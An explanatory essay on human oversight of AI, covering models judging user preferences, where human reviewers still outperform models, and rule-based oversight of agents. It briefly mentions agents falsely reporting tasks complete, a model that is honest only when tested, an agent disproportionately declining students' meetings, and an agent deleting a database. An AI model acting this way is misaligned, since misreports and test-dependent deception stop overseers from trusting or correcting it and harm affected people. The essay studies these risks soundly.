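Users' preferences determine which answer is right, but a model may still judge those preferences better than a single reviewer does. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's users would prefer answer A. A reviewer drawn at random from all the users has a 70% chance of choosing A, so a model that identifies the majority's choice 90% of the time is a better judge. Sending such cases to single reviewers because people are the authority on human preferences would make the labels worse.

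But someone has to check the model's predictions, and only people can supply the evidence. The company could use its 5,000 reviews to put each of 50 questions to 100 people. If the model predicted the majority's answer on 45 of them, its accuracy on similar questions would probably be between 79% and 96%. The company would have to repeat this check as opinions changed. Quick answers may also be a poor record of what people want, since participants in an earlier experiment rarely noticed that someone had swapped their choices. The company might use the same hours better by asking fewer questions and allowing more time for discussion.

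Such checks can't rule out a model that predicts honestly when it is being tested and misleads people when it isn't. Being able to predict a decision also doesn't give the predictor the right to make it. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. So the preference argument supports a lasting role for people in supplying evidence and granting permission, but it is a weak reason to have them label every case that involves a preference.

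### Where do people still lead?

In the routing experiments, people corrected models on cultural questions and unsafe household tasks, but those models are no longer current. A company therefore has to test where its reviewers still do better than today's models. This is fairly easy with old cases that have known answers, but open-ended judgements, such as deciding which safety research to do, have no known answers to check against.

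During training, a computer can often check a model's answers in mathematics and programming, but it can't do that for research proposals. A model that is excellent at mathematics and programming therefore may not be good at research proposals. Suppose a company asks its AI rater to choose the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, and the rater agrees with a panel of experts on 65. That level of agreement alone wouldn't show that the experts are the better judges.

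However, the experts' labels are opinions, so a model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them and get a low score. A stronger test would be whether the proposals a model prefers produce more useful results, but that takes years to learn. Until then, it makes sense to keep people in charge of these choices, especially since the choices are few enough for experts to spend hours on each.

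### From judging cases to setting rules

If people are most useful for deciding an AI system's aims and finding its recurring faults, they might do better to set rules instead of judging individual cases. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this approach for agents. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the time the agent was supposed to save.

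Instead, she writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Later she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. The instructions also determine when a person gets a case, as a router's cut-off does, so Baum and colleagues see this approach as an addition to case-by-case review.

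Inspection can reveal problems that don't show up in any single case. In their example, the agent has a sound reason each time it declines a meeting, but it declines students more often than other people because students tend to ask at short notice. Suppose it declined 30 of 60 requests from students and 30 of 240 from everyone else. A reviewer would approve any one of these refusals, but comparing the rates, 50% and 12.5%, would show that the agent was undermining the group leader's commitment to her students, which she had never thought to write down.

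For this to work, the instructions have to preserve the reasons behind each rule so that the agent can handle exceptions. The records have to be readable in practice, which a million machine-written justifications would not be. Changes also have to take effect without retraining the model each time. Baum and colleagues would hold the group leader answerable for harm within her area of responsibility even if she did nothing wrong. She would owe those affected an explanation, but would not necessarily deserve blame. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions because of how its provider built it, the provider is answerable too.

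A company can write a policy, schedule inspections and file the reports without changing anything its agents do. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre and accept that their proposal doesn't prevent it. The four tests apply here too. The company can count how many rules changed after the last inspection and check whether its agents' behaviour changed with them.

The work is also demanding, because somebody has to read the records regularly and keep the rules consistent with one another. Baum and colleagues expect the arrangement to fail if that person gets no time or support for it. The records may also be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which some deployed agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed that it wasn't. An inspector who read only the agents' reports would have missed this, so inspections need evidence that the agent didn't write.

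Rules also fail in cases nobody foresaw. If the group leader tells her agent to decline unsolicited requests from journalists, it might turn away an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. She can apologise and add an exception the next day. But if the unforeseen case is the deletion of a database, revising the rule won't restore it, so a person still needs to approve actions that can't be undone.

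For some decisions, critics want a person to judge every case however good the rules are. In the debate over autonomous weapons that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, one scholar held that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures preserves meaningful human control, while others insisted that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The AI Act requires people to judge each case in one civilian use. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

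People who write rules also need experience judging cases. The group leader noticed the problem with her students because she knew what supervising them involves, and someone who had only ever written policies might have concluded from the same figures that the calendar was efficient. A company that moves all its reviewers to rule-writing could therefore lose the experience that made their rules good, so it would still need some of them to judge ordinary cases. Baum and colleagues conclude that a company should put off deploying a high-risk agent if nobody can meet the conditions for this kind of oversight with current technology.
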